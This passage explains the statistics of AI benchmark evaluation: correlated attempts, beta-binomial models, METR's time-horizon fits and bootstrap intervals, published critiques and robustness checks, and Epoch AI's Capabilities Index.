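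A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks led to the same conclusions as ordinary t-tests, with GPT-4o ahead on two. Neither analysis paired the systems' answers to the same questions. Pairing would probably have made both more precise. Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies inside the other's. With little data, this rule can treat systems as equivalent when they are not. If two systems each answer 10 of 20 questions correctly, their intervals are identical, although their true accuracies could easily differ by 20 points.

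The remaining example deals directly with correlated runs. Four language models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues compared a standard logistic mixed model with a *beta-binomial* version, which gives each combination of system and task its own success probability, drawn at random around the predicted one. If ρ is the resulting correlation between attempts, the number of successes in n attempts has variance

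np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The variance in the beta-binomial model is the ordinary binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. The model scored substantially better on a measure of how well it would predict new results, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations of agents. Using it, they found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

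### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is an item response measure in which human working time takes the place of difficulty. METR (2026) describes the current method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The probability that a model completes a task that takes a human t hours is

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, using about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks and typically eight attempts per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the results, gives six attempts as the standard for new evaluations.

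#### How METR handles related tasks

A family can contain up to 20 tasks, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For a simple average, GLS would give each task in a family of m a weight proportional to 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. METR's weights match this if ρ = 1/(√m + 1), which is 0.41 for a family of two and 0.20 for a family of 16, so they are a rough version of GLS with a plausible correlation. The exact weights matter little, because dropping them changes the horizons by less than 10%.

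METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap, which resamples families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve each time. This allows for correlation within families and between attempts, even though the fit treats attempts as independent. It is like keeping an OLS estimate and clustering its standard error. The statistical work that Jo and Wilson follow recommends resampling only families, the highest level. Resampling families already captures the noise from their tasks and attempts, so resampling those as well counts some of the noise twice and tends to make the interval slightly too wide.

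METR also resamples separately for each AI model. That is fine for a single model's horizon, but an interval for the difference between two models' horizons should use the same resampled tasks for both, so that shared errors cancel.

Repeated attempts at the same task add little information. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between attempts is 0.67, and six attempts give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

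Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured this dependence across 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If attempts were independent once human time is known, an AI model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model includes a random effect for each family and a beta-binomial correlation between attempts, so it gives less weight to repeated attempts at the same task. They point out that, as with OLS, wrongly assuming independence needn't make the fitted success curve itself wrong.

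#### How wide the intervals are

The intervals are wide even after so much testing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model is close to the highest level the test can measure. Tasks that it almost always completes provide little information, and the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so the data barely limit how high the horizon could be. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

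shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, objects that sweeping conclusions about AI progress rest on only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. The same critique shows how the curve can misfit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and this pulled the whole curve down. METR largely accepts the point about numbers and considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. The bootstrap does include that source, which is why the intervals are so wide.

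#### What the intervals leave out

A bootstrap reproduces the variation between tasks but not errors in the fitted curve or in the human times. METR and an independent analyst have estimated how much some of these errors could affect the 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' horizons |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
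| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Allowing for failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

The last row comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), and the others come from METR. The corrections partly offset each other, so it isn't clear that the published horizons are too high overall.

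Because of the curve's shape, better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures force a gentler slope, which extends the curve to longer tasks. Using one slope for all AI models predicted held-out task families better than fitting a slope for each, so pooling again helped when data were scarce.

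METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its intervals. But in METR's data, tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a curve fitted on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily misjudges AI models with horizons in this range. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this flat stretch, their estimates for some older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Their statistical models also predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures, though the gain came largely from AI models in the 2-to-30-minute range. Because of the flat stretch, going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

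Estimates of horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a Bayesian two-parameter item response model and concluded that METR's horizons for 80% success were wrong by an order of magnitude. METR's own alternative curves changed them by a factor of two at most. Moss also found that several patterns of growth fit the data about equally well.

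ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, in which shared errors cancel, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could change more if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the error would then grow with task length.

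Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help limit the upper end of the intervals. But people have to judge some of the open-ended work. In one task, for example, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The graders' leniency or strictness shifts such scores together, and resampling the tasks can't detect that shift.

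### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several of them. A logistic curve for each benchmark links a model's index to its expected score. The steeper the curve, the more sharply the benchmark separates models, but over a narrower range of ability.

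The main sampling unit for this index is the benchmark. Adding questions to a benchmark makes its score more precise, but doesn't reduce the error that arises if a model is unusually good at that kind of test. Related benchmarks can also share this error. Suppose a model has taken ten equally weighted benchmarks, five of them in programming, and the leftover correlation between the programming results is 0.5. Those five provide as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent benchmarks. Resampling individual questions would not account for this correlation, and resampling individual benchmarks would still make the interval too narrow. Resampling groups of related benchmarks would account for it, but with so few groups the interval would be unreliable.
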